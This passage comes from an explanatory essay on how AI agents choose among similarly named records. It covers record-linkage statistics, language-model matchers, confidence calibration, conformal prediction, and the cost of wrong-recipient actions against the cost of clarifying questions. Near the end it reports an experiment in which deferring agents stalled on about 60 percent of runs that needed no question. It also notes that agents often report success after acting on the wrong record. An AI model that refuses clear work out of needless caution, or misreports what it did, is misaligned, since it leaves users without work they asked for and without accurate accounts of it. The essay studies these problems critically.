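Treating the fields as independent isn't always a mistake. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 comparison in which allowing for dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. An agent facing a collision usually has only fields that distinguish people poorly. If it had a detail as good as a date of birth, it would have little need for weaker evidence, such as who had been at a launch.

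One remedy is to merge the related fields. The agent can treat launch work and recent contact as a single field with four outcomes (both, launch only, contact only, neither), each with its own pair of probabilities. This gives the figure of 0.57 above. However, each yes-or-no field added to the merger doubles the number of outcomes, so the developer needs more past cases to estimate the probabilities. A simpler remedy is to drop one of the fields. *FlexRL* (2026), a record linkage program, warns when two fields are associated, as occupation and sex were in its example data, and suggests merging them or dropping one.

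### How language models do it instead

Agents don't normally calculate any of this. The language model reads the request and the search results and picks a record. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, distinguish three ways of matching records with a language model:

- A *bi-encoder* turns each record into a list of numbers separately and then compares the lists.
- A *cross-encoder* reads both records together and produces a score.
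- A *generative matcher* reads both records and writes an answer such as "yes" or "no".

An agent most resembles a generative matcher, which normally gives no score. Zhang and colleagues trained all three kinds of matcher on nine collections of records, using models of several sizes. Generative matchers did about as well as cross-encoders on data similar to the training data, and did better mainly when the test data was different. Larger models were not always better, because they tended to rely more on shortcuts that worked only in the training data.

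Language models can be very good at judging a single pair of records. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on records from sanctions lists and similar sources, where human analysts had decided which ones described the same person or company. One pair describes two men named Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers and different national identity numbers, but an older matcher, which adds up weighted features such as name similarity, gave the pair a score of 0.98.

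The older matcher scored 91.3 and the best language model 99.0 on F1, a measure that accounts for both false and missed matches and where 100 is perfect. These scores overstate how well both methods work, because about a third of the pairs are matches that follow automatically from other matches, and answering "yes" every time would score 87.0. The gap between the methods is still large. The older matcher mostly erred by accepting too many pairs, while the language models had trouble with names written in different alphabets.

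With a model, nobody has to define the fields in advance. The model can use an email saying "Alex ran the launch with me" even though the address book has no field for that. But nobody can see how much each detail counted or separate the evidence from the prior, and details that should not matter can then affect the decision.

The amount of text a model sees about a candidate can affect how readily it accepts a match. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, showed models either one or sixteen verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to it. With sixteen, the models were much more likely to accept a record from a different company with a similar name. The false match rate rose by between 13.5 and 32.3 percentage points in six open models, by 24.0 points in Claude Sonnet 5 and by 22.0 in Claude Haiku 5.5. The models also accepted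 more of the correct records, but their ability to distinguish correct records from incorrect ones improved only slightly.

False matches probably rose because each new record gave the models another detail that the wrong company happened to share. The length of the text was not the cause, since repeating one record sixteen times reduced false matches in five of the six open models. The rise did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with a full address was enough to identify a company.

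If agents behave the same way, they would need less evidence to choose an Alex with hundreds of emails in the search results than an Alex with three. The number of emails would act as a prior that nobody chose. Mistakes could also build on each other. When Han and colleagues put one record from the wrong company among the verified ones, every open model became more likely to accept that company's other records. Similarly, an agent that saved a note about Kumar under Chen's name could become more likely to accept Kumar's other records as Chen's.

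The order of the candidates can also affect which one a model chooses. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models lists of 5 to 160 options with one right answer. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly favored options near the top. Shuffling the list several times and combining the answers, or choosing in stages from small groups, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for the longest lists. Petrova and colleagues found that order made little difference to models choosing files, but they had told the models to ignore it. *LELA* (2026) found that smaller models were more sensitive to order, and that the position of "none" in the list hardly mattered.

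Judging the candidates one at a time makes their order matter less, as *CaRL-EM* (2026) found with lists of ten. But it brings back the problem of the two Alices, because the model may output "yes" for both Chen and Kumar.

A generative matcher's output can be turned into a numeric score. For the open models, Han and colleagues divided the probability that the next word would be "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The Claude models did not provide these probabilities, so the researchers asked each question three times and took the majority answer. Even when available, the probabilities can be useless for comparing candidates. When shown sixteen records, one open model gave a "yes" probability that rounded to exactly 1 for 12.4 percent of the records from the wrong company.

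A developer could combine the two approaches by having the model answer a narrow question about each candidate, such as "Did this person work on the launch?", and doing the arithmetic in ordinary code. This would keep the model's ability to read emails while making the priors and weights visible. None of these studies tested this on agents. The m- and u-probabilities would have to describe the model's answers, not the facts. If one person in ten worked on the launch, but the model also answers "yes" for one in ten of those who did not, the u-probability is 0.19 instead of 0.1, and a "yes" is only about half as strong as evidence.

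## Checking that the confidence can be believed

The scores in the example gave Alex Chen a probability of 0.84. That figure is useful only if the agent is right about 84 percent of the time when it reports 0.84. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the choice is right. To check it, a developer collects past requests whose correct record is known, groups the agent's choices by stated confidence, and counts how many in each group were right. The table shows these counts for 300 invented requests.

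| Stated confidence | Requests | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80% | 15 points |
| 0.84 | 100 | 65% | 19 points |
| 0.60 | 100 | 45% | 15 points |

This agent is overconfident in every group. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the *expected calibration error*. Here it is about 0.16, and a perfectly calibrated agent would score 0.

The agent's confidence is still informative, because the agent is right more often when it is more confident. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The agent in the table scores 0.67.

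An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which requests to ask about.

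Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor ranking. A developer who knows that a score of 0.84 means a 65 percent chance of being right can replace one number with the other without changing the order of the scores. For this reason, Ye and colleagues treat calibration as secondary when the only question is which actions to hold back. Calibration matters more when the agent has to weigh the chance of a mistake against the harm it would do, since a 16 percent risk might be acceptable where a 35 percent risk is not. Correcting the scores requires past cases with known answers.

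### Asking for 1 percent and getting 6

Census statisticians measured how far a calculated error rate can be from the real one. After a test census of Los Angeles in 1986, the Census Bureau surveyed people again and matched the survey to the census to find people the census had missed. The matching program's operator entered a tolerable false-match rate. The program then used Fellegi and Sunter's method to choose a cutoff and accepted every pair with a match weight above it. Belin's *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques* compared the requested rates with the share of accepted matches that were false.

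| Requested false-match rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.01% | 3.7% |
| 0.001% | 2.2% |
| One in a million | 0.67% |

The actual rate of false matches was always higher than the operator requested, and by a larger factor when the request was stricter. An operator who asked for 1 percent got six times that rate, and one who asked for one in a million got about 6,700 times that rate. Some changes to the request had no effect: the program accepted the same 15,816 pairs, 980 of them false, whether the operator asked for 3 or 4 percent.

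Belin attributes the problem to the assumption that fields agree independently. Suppose 1 percent of pairs of different people share an address and 1 percent share a surname. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that one pair in 10,000 shares both. But people who share an address are often relatives. If half of the pairs with the same address also share a surname, the true rate is one in 200, which is 50 times as high. Each further field that relatives share, such as a telephone number, lowers the calculated rate without making false matches much rarer. The estimates for the strictest cutoffs have the largest errors because they multiply the most rates together.

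Some of the gap may also come from comparing two different rates. The program added up the probabilities of agreement patterns among pairs of different people, whereas Belin counted false matches among accepted pairs. These rates can differ even when the fields are independent.

The Census Bureau's matching experts knew that the calculated cutoffs were unreliable. In practice, somebody read a printout of candidate pairs and set the cutoff where the paired records began to look dissimilar.

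### Borrowing checked cases from another city

Belin's remedy was to learn from pairs that clerks had already checked. The weights of the accepted pairs are a mixture of two overlapping groups, with true matches mostly at high weights and false matches mostly at lower ones. If we know the size and shape of both groups, we can calculate the false-match rate for any cutoff *c*:

false-match rate = *p* × F(*c*) / [*p* × F(*c*) + (1 − *p*) × T(*c*)]

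Here *p* is the share of all pairs that are false matches, F(*c*) is the share of false matches with weights above *c*, and T(*c*) is the share of true matches with weights above *c*.

The method has four steps:

1. In a city where clerks have checked the pairs, find a transformation that gives the weights in each group roughly the shape of a bell curve. Note the ratio between the variances of the two groups.
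2. Apply the same transformation to the weights from a new city, where nobody has checked the pairs.
3. Fit two bell curves to the new weights, keeping the ratio of variances from the first city. The fit estimates the size and center of each group.
4. Use the formula to predict the false-match rate at each cutoff.

The fixed ratio prevents a useless solution in which one curve describes a single pair and the other describes all the rest. The predicted error rate no longer comes from the independence model, although the weights still do.

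Belin tested this with Los Angeles and a 1988 test census of St Louis, using each city to predict the other.

| City predicted | Share of survey records matched | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis | 71.4% | 0.95% | 0.76% |
| St Louis | 73.5% | 1.96% | 1.91% |
| St Louis | 75.2% | 5.39% | 3.75% |
| Los Angeles | 67.2% | 2.34% | 0.35% |
| Los Angeles | 73.5% | 3.30% | 0.77% |
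| Los Angeles | 76.0% | 5.19% | 1.55% |

The St Louis predictions were good at the cutoffs an operator would probably use, but the Los Angeles predictions were several times too high. Overestimating is safer than the original error because it leads to unnecessary review instead of unnoticed false matches, but Belin warned that the method might not always err in this direction. The share of false matches also differed between the cities, at 5.9 percent in Los Angeles and 9.7 percent in St Louis when Belin accepted enough pairs to match 80 percent of the survey records. The predictions are sensitive to this share, which has to come from the new city's own data.

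Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, developed the method further. It performed well on census data. In simulations that broke its assumptions, it overstated false-match rates only slightly on average. Winkler, in *Advanced Methods for Record Linkage*, found it accurate in a narrow range of situations. It needs suitable checked cases and a clear separation between the two groups of weights, and it produced no answer when the weights allowed for dependence between fields.

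The Census Bureau later applied the approach to the system that assigns identifiers to people across its files, according to *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System* (2014). Estimating the false match rate without checked cases is harder still, and *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007) concludes that it is probably impossible in general.

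### Three signals from a language model

A developer can get three main signals of confidence from a language model. The developer can ask the model to state a number, as in "I am 80 percent sure". The developer can also read the probability the model gives each *token* (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, or run the same request several times and see how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. The developer therefore has to test whichever signal the agent will use.

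Ye and colleagues compared several scores for tool calls. They gave eight small open models requests that needed one or more calls, and checked whether each call had the right function and details. The table combines the results for four kinds of task.

| Score | Ranking (AUROC) | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole call | 0.76 | Too low |
| Average probability per token | 0.71 | Much too high |
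| Probability of the least certain token | 0.72 | Slightly too low |
| The model's judgment of its own call | 0.68 | Too low |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.72 | Gives no probability |

Most tokens in a tool call are there only because the format requires them. The models gave the average token a probability of 0.97, although fewer than 90 percent of their calls were right. When an agent emails a contract, the few tokens that identify the recipient matter most here, and averaging them with brackets and field names hides any doubt about which Alex to choose. Ye and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the tokens that could make a call right or wrong. This reduced the calibration error for the whole call from 0.147 to 0.091 but hardly changed the ranking.

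Repeated sampling worked less well because the models often produced the same call each time. In one wrong call the researchers examined, the samples differed only in punctuation. Samples can therefore agree because the model keeps making the same mistake. More samples, or more randomness in each, improved the ranking but cost more.

These scores were imperfect but useful. Holding back the most uncertain 30 percent of calls raised accuracy among the rest from 79 to 86 percent on the task that required several calls and a choice of functions. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) found something similar for references. Its models linked names in tables to entries in a knowledge base such as Wikidata. Uncertainty scores helped identify the less accurate links for people to review.

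A developer with access to a model's inner workings can also use them to estimate confidence. *MICE for CATs* (2025) compares what each layer of the model would have output with the final answer, then trains a small classifier to estimate confidence from the comparison. For tool calls by Llama 3 models, this matched or beat the other methods on calibration.

Many commercial models provide neither token probabilities nor access to their layers, so stated confidence is often the only measure available without much extra computation, but it is often unreliable. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested five models on shopping, household and website tasks and found all of them overconfident. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the task and prompt. With the simplest prompt, its final confidence ranked successes above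 failures well on the shopping tasks (0.86, where 0.5 is chance) but did worse than chance on the website tasks (0.42).

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. The agents were also overconfident late in long tasks, which the researchers could not see when they pooled all the steps. Even confidence that is well calibrated at each step is a poor guide to success on the whole task. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time at each step, with independent errors, completes 50 steps without a mistake only 61 percent of the time.

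Looking things up can make overconfidence worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model's stated confidence with and without tools, on questions it got wrong both ways. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence was 0.88 without a search tool and 0.95 after training to use one. On a set of mathematics problems, training with a tool for running code lowered the average from 0.97 to 0.89. The researchers suggest that search results are noisy but look like evidence, whereas running code gives definite feedback. An address book lookup shares features of both, since it returns exact records but finding an Alex doesn't confirm that the user meant that one.

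Training can reduce the problem. Xuan and colleagues rewarded models for right answers, more so when confidence was higher, and penalized confidence in wrong ones. This cut calibration error by as much as 68 percent. A trained model may still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training lowered the calibration error of confidence based on repeated samples from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of questions. On unfamiliar ones, the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, still slightly worse than the untrained model's error on familiar questions.

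The models in the tool-call and search studies were small, and GPT-5.1 is older than the models that did best in Zhao and colleagues' tests of hidden and counted records. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a developer would have to check.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the answer

When two reservations fit "Sophia Silva" equally well, even a perfect model should give each a probability of 0.5. The doubt comes from the request, and perhaps only the user can settle it. If the request is clear but the model is unsure whether "S. Silva" in the database is the same person, another lookup may be enough. A single confidence figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of doubt.

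A model may also show no doubt when a question has no single obvious answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to predict the score a reviewer would give a paper. People differ on such scores, but the model gave one score a probability close to 1 and the others close to 0. Similarly, an agent that always picks the first Sophia Silva would give the same answer in every sample.

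Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, argue that any score based on a model's responses mixes the two kinds of doubt. They calculate doubt about the request from the details the tool needs. If the user has left a detail open and *n* values remain possible, each gets a probability of 1/*n*, so two matching reservations get 0.5 each, however confident the model is. This method ignores history that makes one value more likely, such as the user's frequent messages to Alex Kumar. It also needs a complete list of candidates. If the search misses one of the two reservations, the other gets a probability of 1.

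Matsnev instead has the model give one number for its confidence in the next action and another for how much the user has left unspecified. The second runs from 0 for a fully specified request to 1 for one missing critical details, and at 0.5 or higher the agent must ask. Matsnev tested this on tasks in which half the requests lacked a detail, such as the color of a shirt.

The separate number helped most models, though by very different amounts. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83 percent of the incomplete requests, up from 30 percent with a single confidence figure. GPT-5.1 did so on only 11 percent, up from 9. The extra instructions may have made the agents slightly worse at their tasks, since average success across all the tests was 27.0 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for the simplest prompt.

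### Keeping every candidate that might be right

*Conformal prediction* is a way to decide when to ask without trusting the model's confidence as a probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced it for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" might see a metal bowl and a plastic one. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows when applied to an agent choosing a record:

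1. Collect past requests for which the right record is known, say 99 of them.
2. For each request, note the score that the agent gave to the right record.
3. Choose a target, say 90 percent. Sort the 99 scores from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cutoff, because 90 percent of 99 + 1 is 90.
4. For a new request, keep every candidate that scores at least as high as the cutoff.
5. If exactly one candidate remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask.

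Suppose the 90th score is 0.12, which makes 0.12 the cutoff. Chen (0.84) and Kumar (0.15) stay in, while Ortiz and "none of these" drop out, so the agent asks which of the two the user meant. If the cutoff were 0.20, only Chen would remain and the agent would send the contract without asking.

The guarantee holds because, if the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right record is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of reaching the cutoff. The cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probabilities.

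This works even with badly calibrated scores. If an agent is often confident in the wrong record, it has often given the right one a low score, so the cutoff falls, more candidates remain and the agent asks more questions. In tests on kitchen tasks with a target success rate of 85 percent, PaLM-2L needed help in 67 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 86 percent, but both chose the right plan about 87 percent of the time. Without help, PaLM-2L chose the right plan 62 percent of the time.

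The guarantee's most serious limitation in a collision is that it holds only on average over many requests. Suppose one request in 20 is a collision and the target is 95 percent. An agent could exclude the right record in every collision, include it in every other case, and still meet the target. A developer can calibrate on collisions separately if there are enough of them.

The guarantee also depends on several other conditions:

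- The new requests have to resemble the old ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues note that this is hard to maintain in long tasks, because an agent's earlier choices affect what it sees later. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating on whole tasks, using the lowest score from any step.
- The right record has to be available to choose. KnowNo always adds "an option not listed here", and the person supplies the missing answer if that is the right one. When the candidates come from repeated samples, there is a limit to how strict a target can be, as *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) explains, because the right answer may never appear in the samples.
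- The past cases need clear right answers. If people would disagree about whom a request meant, the agent may not reach its target.
- The user has to answer correctly.

An agent can also meet its target and still make a bad decision. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the relationship between such guarantees and people's goals murky. With a single target, the agent treats a contract and a lunch invitation alike, although sending the contract to the wrong person would do much more harm.

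Later work addressed some of these problems. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that KnowNo asked about clear instructions much more often than the paper's own planner did at the same target success rates. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) applied the idea to identifying what a user wants to do. It limits the number of options because a question covering too many would not be useful. An agent with ten possible Alexes has the same problem and might do better to ask for a surname.

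*Conf-Gen* (2026) extends the guarantee to a whole conversation. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions before it answers, though a higher probability requires more questions. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) ranks answers by how often they appear in repeated samples, so it works with models that don't provide token probabilities.

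### When 0.84 means 65 percent

Suppose the operator allows the agent to send contracts without asking when its confidence in the recipient is at least 0.80. The agent is 0.84 confident that the user meant Chen, so it sends the contract to Chen. If that confidence were accurate, 16 of every 100 contracts sent at 0.84 would go to the wrong person. If the agent is right only 65 percent of the time at that confidence, 35 will. Replacing 0.84 with 0.65 puts Chen below the threshold, so the agent asks the user before sending.

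The developer needs enough past cases to detect overconfidence. If the agent was right in 13 of 20 choices it made with about 0.84 confidence, the usual margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy could still be 84 percent. If it was right in 65 of 100, the margin is about 9 points, and the overconfidence is clear.

Even then, 65 percent is an average over every request that produced a score of about 0.84. Many of those requests may have been easier than choosing among three people named Alex, and if so, the agent would make that choice correctly less than 65 percent of the time. The developer should check collisions separately if there are enough of them.

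If Chen's probability should be 0.65, the agent also needs to know how to divide the other 0.35. Kumar had 0.15 and the remaining options about 0.01, which leaves 0.19 to assign. If the agent's past mistakes mostly came from choosing the wrong one of two people it had found, much of this probably belongs to Kumar. If they mostly came from searches that missed the right person, it belongs to "none of these", and asking "Chen or Kumar?" would leave out the most likely alternative to Chen. The developer should therefore record whom the user meant each time, as well as whether the agent was right.

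## Putting a cost on the wrong record and on the question

If the agent is right about the recipient 65 percent of the time, asking every time prevents 35 mistakes for every 100 questions the user answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with the trouble of answering a question. There is little data on either for AI agents, but regulators have counted similar mistakes by people, and many banks now run a check before transfers that works much like an agent's question.

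### The parts of the cost

Suppose the user meant Alex Chen and the agent sends the contract to Alex Kumar. The cost has four parts:

- *The task left undone.* Chen still doesn't have the contract, and a deadline may pass.
- *Harm to the person whose record the agent used.* Kumar loses only the time it takes to read a puzzling email. An agent that cancels the wrong Sophia Silva's reservation could leave a stranger without a flight.
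- *Disclosure of private information.* Kumar has now seen the terms of the contract.
- *Repair.* The user has to apologize, ask Kumar to delete the file, send it to Chen, and perhaps report a data breach.

Declining also leaves the task undone, but the user finds out at once and can do it another way. After a wrong-entity action, the agent will probably report that it has sent the contract, so the user may not learn of the mistake until Chen asks where the contract is.

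The user answers the questions, but a stranger may lose a flight if the agent picks the wrong record. An operator who counts only users' complaints will therefore underestimate the harm.

### Reversibility, visibility and delay

Babu and Indukuri graded the actions in their tests by how much harm acting on the wrong target could do. The first three columns below follow their scale, and the last adds circumstances that could change the level.

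| Level | Action | Example of a mistake | What could change the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Read or retrieve | Opening the wrong document | Higher if it holds a stranger's private details |
| Medium | Draft or prepare | Drafting a reply in the wrong thread | Higher if another program sends drafts automatically |
| High | Send, share or update | Emailing the wrong person | Lower if that person could already see the file |
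| Critical | Delete, cancel or close | Deleting the wrong file | Lower if the user can restore it |

A developer can apply this scale easily, because the level depends only on which tool the agent is about to use. But the order isn't always right. A user can restore a deleted file from the trash in seconds, whereas once Kumar has read the contract, nobody can undo that.

Reversibility can be put into a simple formula. If a mistake causes a loss *L*, and the user can recover a share *r* of it by spending *K* on repairs, the total cost is:

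cost = *K* + (1 − *r*) × *L*

*r* is close to 1 for a deleted file with a backup, so only the repair matters. Once somebody has read disclosed information, *r* is close to 0.

It is easy to overestimate *r*. *Confirmation of Payee* (2019) explains that the UK's Payment Systems Regulator first assumed that people who accidentally paid the wrong account usually got their money back, so it counted no benefit from preventing such mistakes. It then asked banks for data and learned that payers recovered only a little more than a third of the money on average. At that rate, sending £1,000 to the wrong account costs the payer about £650, plus the effort of recovering the rest.

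The recoverable share usually shrinks with time. An airline may reinstate a cancelled reservation within minutes, but not after reselling the seat. Faster systems leave less time to catch a mistake. A payer who notices the wrong name a minute after an instant transfer has probably lost control of the money. Instant transfers made up 35.6 percent of credit transfers in Europe's shared payments area in early 2026, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026).

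A mistake usually does more harm when outsiders can see it. A draft addressed to Kumar does no harm until the agent sends it. But outsiders can also help reveal the mistake. Kumar might reply within minutes to ask whether the contract was meant for someone else, whereas a wrong phone number in a customer's record could go unnoticed until somebody dials it. Wrong changes to internal records may therefore do more harm than they first appear to.

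### Emails to the wrong person

Emailing data to the wrong person is the most common type of incident in the UK's official data-breach statistics. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) received 1,744 reports of it in 2023, according to Beyond Encryption, which sells secure email software. That was 16 percent of all reported incidents and more than the 1,230 ransomware attacks. Another 690 reports concerned data sent to the wrong person by post or fax. Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025) puts misdirected email at 21 percent of incidents in the last three months of 2024, again the largest share of any type. It attributes this partly to email programs that suggest recipients as the user types.

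We can't calculate from these figures how often people choose the wrong recipient, because nobody knows how many emails they cover, and many mistakes go unnoticed or unreported. The figures also don't measure the harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons attributes 10 percent of the cyber incidents it handled in 2024 to misdirected communications, so at least some of these mistakes were serious enough to involve lawyers.

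The harm probably varies widely between cases. The ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025* lists misdirected email as the most common type of breach in Guernsey in the last quarter of 2025. The regulator rated 12 of the 61 breaches of all types as high-risk, but it's unclear how many of the 12 were misdirected emails.

In March 2025 Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, caused a political scandal by mistakenly adding the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg to a group on the messaging app Signal in which senior officials discussed planned strikes in Yemen. According to press reports, Waltz's phone had earlier suggested saving Goldberg's number under a colleague's name. No AI agent was involved, but if the reports are right, the address book was already wrong before anyone created the group, so an agent that looked up the colleague would also have found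 Goldberg's number.

### Payments to the wrong account

Bank transfers offer better evidence, because banks have introduced a check and measured the results. UK banks used to direct a transfer by the account number and the *sort code*, a six-digit routing number. They could not check whether the account belonged to the person the payer had named, so a payer who mistyped one digit could send money to a stranger.

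The UK's solution, Confirmation of Payee, began in 2020. When a customer enters a new payee, their bank asks the receiving bank whether the name matches the account. If it matches, the customer can go ahead. If it nearly matches, they see the account holder's actual name. If it doesn't match, they get a warning and decide whether to continue.

Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check, Verification of Payee, since October 2025. Better Regulation's *Article 5c Verification of the payee in the case of credit transfers* (2024) reproduces the legal text, which requires the bank to run the check before letting the payer authorize the transfer. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible answers: match, close match, no match and verification not possible.

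The first three answers resemble link, possible link and non-link in record linkage, but the payer makes the final decision. The banks also have an easier task than an agent choosing between three people named Alex, because the account number already identifies one candidate and the name is a separate clue.

The UK check seems to have prevented many mistakes. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) reports that the share of payments on the Faster Payments network that were misdirected fell by between a quarter and a third from mid-2020 to the end of 2021. The regulator at first required the check only from the six largest banking groups, then extended the rule. By July 2026, more than 320 providers offered the check and customers used it over 2 million times a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026). The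 same paper reports that claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen 59 percent since the launch.

Pay.UK's *Shaping payments in Australia* (2025) explains that the 59 percent refers to claims as a share of all Faster Payments sent. It compares the rate before and after the check, so other changes may account for part of the difference. For example, the rate would also fall if people made more of their payments to accounts they had used before, where mistakes are rarer. The regulator had expected the check to prevent 70 percent of misdirected payments in its first year and 75 percent after that. The results look more modest than that, but the forecast covered scams as well as accidents, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

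The European figures show how often such a check raises a doubt. The first column of results covers December and January and comes from *Verification of Payee*, an article by Cazenave and Hollette, two managers at the French bank Natixis. The second is for Luxembourg and comes from *Verification of Payee* (2025) by ABBL, the country's banking association.

| Answer | Natixis article | Luxembourg |
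|---|---|---|
| Match | 66% | 60% |
| Close match | 13% | 19% |
| No match | 19% | 14% |
| No answer or not possible | 2% | 7% |

Of the 19 percent of these transfers that drew a warning, a large share were probably going to the right account, though the figures don't show how many. Cazenave and Hollette point out that a company's legal name often differs from the one on its invoices or even its bank documents, so a payer who copies the name correctly may still get a warning.

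This also makes a survey by Latvia's central bank hard to interpret. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that 68 percent of people had noticed the name check, and that half of those said it or similar services had helped prevent incorrect transfers. Some of them may have corrected a spelling on a payment that would have reached the right person anyway.

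### What a question costs

The simplest part of the cost of asking is the time it takes to answer. Winkler's figures for the US Census of Agriculture imply that clerks spent about 29 seconds on each possible duplicate in 1987 and 20 seconds in 1992.

Answering an agent's question probably takes longer than that. The clerks were already looking at records, but a user has to stop other work, remember what the task was, and then go back. The time also depends on the person. The UK regulator noted in 2019 that the extra step in a payment would be harder for some older or disabled people and for those whose first language isn't English.

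Small delays can add up. The regulator's 2019 list of costs for Confirmation of Payee included £45 million to build the service, £10 million to publicize it and £1.8 million a year to run it, but not payers' time. Pay.UK counted 65 million checks a month in 2025. If each check took the payer an extra five seconds, payers would spend more than a million extra hours a year on them. The regulator limited this burden by requiring a check only for the first payment to a new account. Similarly, an agent could remember the user's answer and reuse it if the next request clearly refers to the same person.

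Users may also give up when they see a question. Cazenave and Hollette report that the check had little effect on the number of transfers, although banks had worried that people would abandon them after a warning. This is reassuring but not conclusive for agents, because people with a bill to pay have few alternatives to a transfer, while users annoyed by an agent can stop using it and do the task by hand.

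A question causes a much longer delay when nobody is there to answer it. Suppose a user starts a long task at 6:00 p.m. and goes home. If the agent asks at 6:05 which Alex the user meant, the task could wait 15 hours for an answer that takes 20 seconds to give. How much the delay matters depends on the deadline and on whether the agent can work on other parts of the task in the meantime.

Businesses face a similar problem when they send payments in large files. Under the terms in Convera's *Verification of Payee*, a business that opts in to the check must deal with every response before its payments can proceed. If a file of 500 payments produced close matches and mismatches at the rates in the Natixis article, somebody would have to look at about 160 payments. Most businesses opt out. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* puts the opt-out rate in January 2026 at 80 percent for ordinary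 transfers sent in files and 67 percent for instant ones.

These rates suggest that many businesses would rather accept some risk than hold up a whole file, but other explanations are possible. Convera opts its customers out of the check by default for bulk payments on several of its systems. Cazenave and Hollette found that most of their corporate clients were still deciding how to fit the check into their software.

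Babu and Indukuri's experiment measures more directly how much work an agent can leave unfinished by being careful. Agents that acted directly completed 74 percent of tasks correctly, while agents that had to defer when unsure completed 31.7 percent and deferred on the rest. The deferring agents never acted on the wrong record, but only 8.3 percent of the runs involved truly ambiguous requests. In most of the runs where they deferred, the request and the available records pointed to one right answer.

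Babu and Indukuri nevertheless report no unnecessary questions, because they counted a question as unnecessary only if no other record resembled the target. If we count every question that the agents could have answered from the available information, they asked unnecessarily in about 60 percent of runs.

Users who see too many questions may also approve them without reading, which would make each question less useful. The first European figures give some reason for concern, since roughly a third of checks produced a close match or no match.

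### Setting a rough ratio

The agent needs only the ratio of the two costs, which is the largest number of questions worth asking to prevent one mistake. Doubling both costs would not change the ratio or the decision.

An operator can ask users or managers directly how many unnecessary questions they would answer to prevent one mistake. Someone who can't say what a misdirected contract costs may still be able to choose between 10, 100 and 1,000 questions. The answers will be rough, but the operator can at least use them to weigh opening the wrong document differently from deleting it.

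One can also estimate a range for each part of the cost. The table gives invented ranges for sending the contract to the wrong Alex, measured in the user's working time.

| Part of the cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Task left undone | 10 minutes | 7 hours |
| Harm to the wrong Alex | None | 1 hour |
| Disclosure | None | 40 hours |
| Repair | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| **Total for a mistake** | **30 minutes** | **50 hours** |
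| **One question** | **30 seconds** | **5 minutes** |

The lowest ratio divides the smallest estimate for a mistake, 30 minutes, by the largest for a question, 5 minutes, which gives 6. The highest is 50 hours divided by 30 seconds, or 6,000. Even this wide range may be enough to decide whether to ask. If the agent has a 35 percent chance of choosing the wrong Alex, sending the contract without asking loses, on average, at least as much time as 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 questions would take. Asking is therefore better even at the lowest ratio, provided that the answer settles who the user meant.

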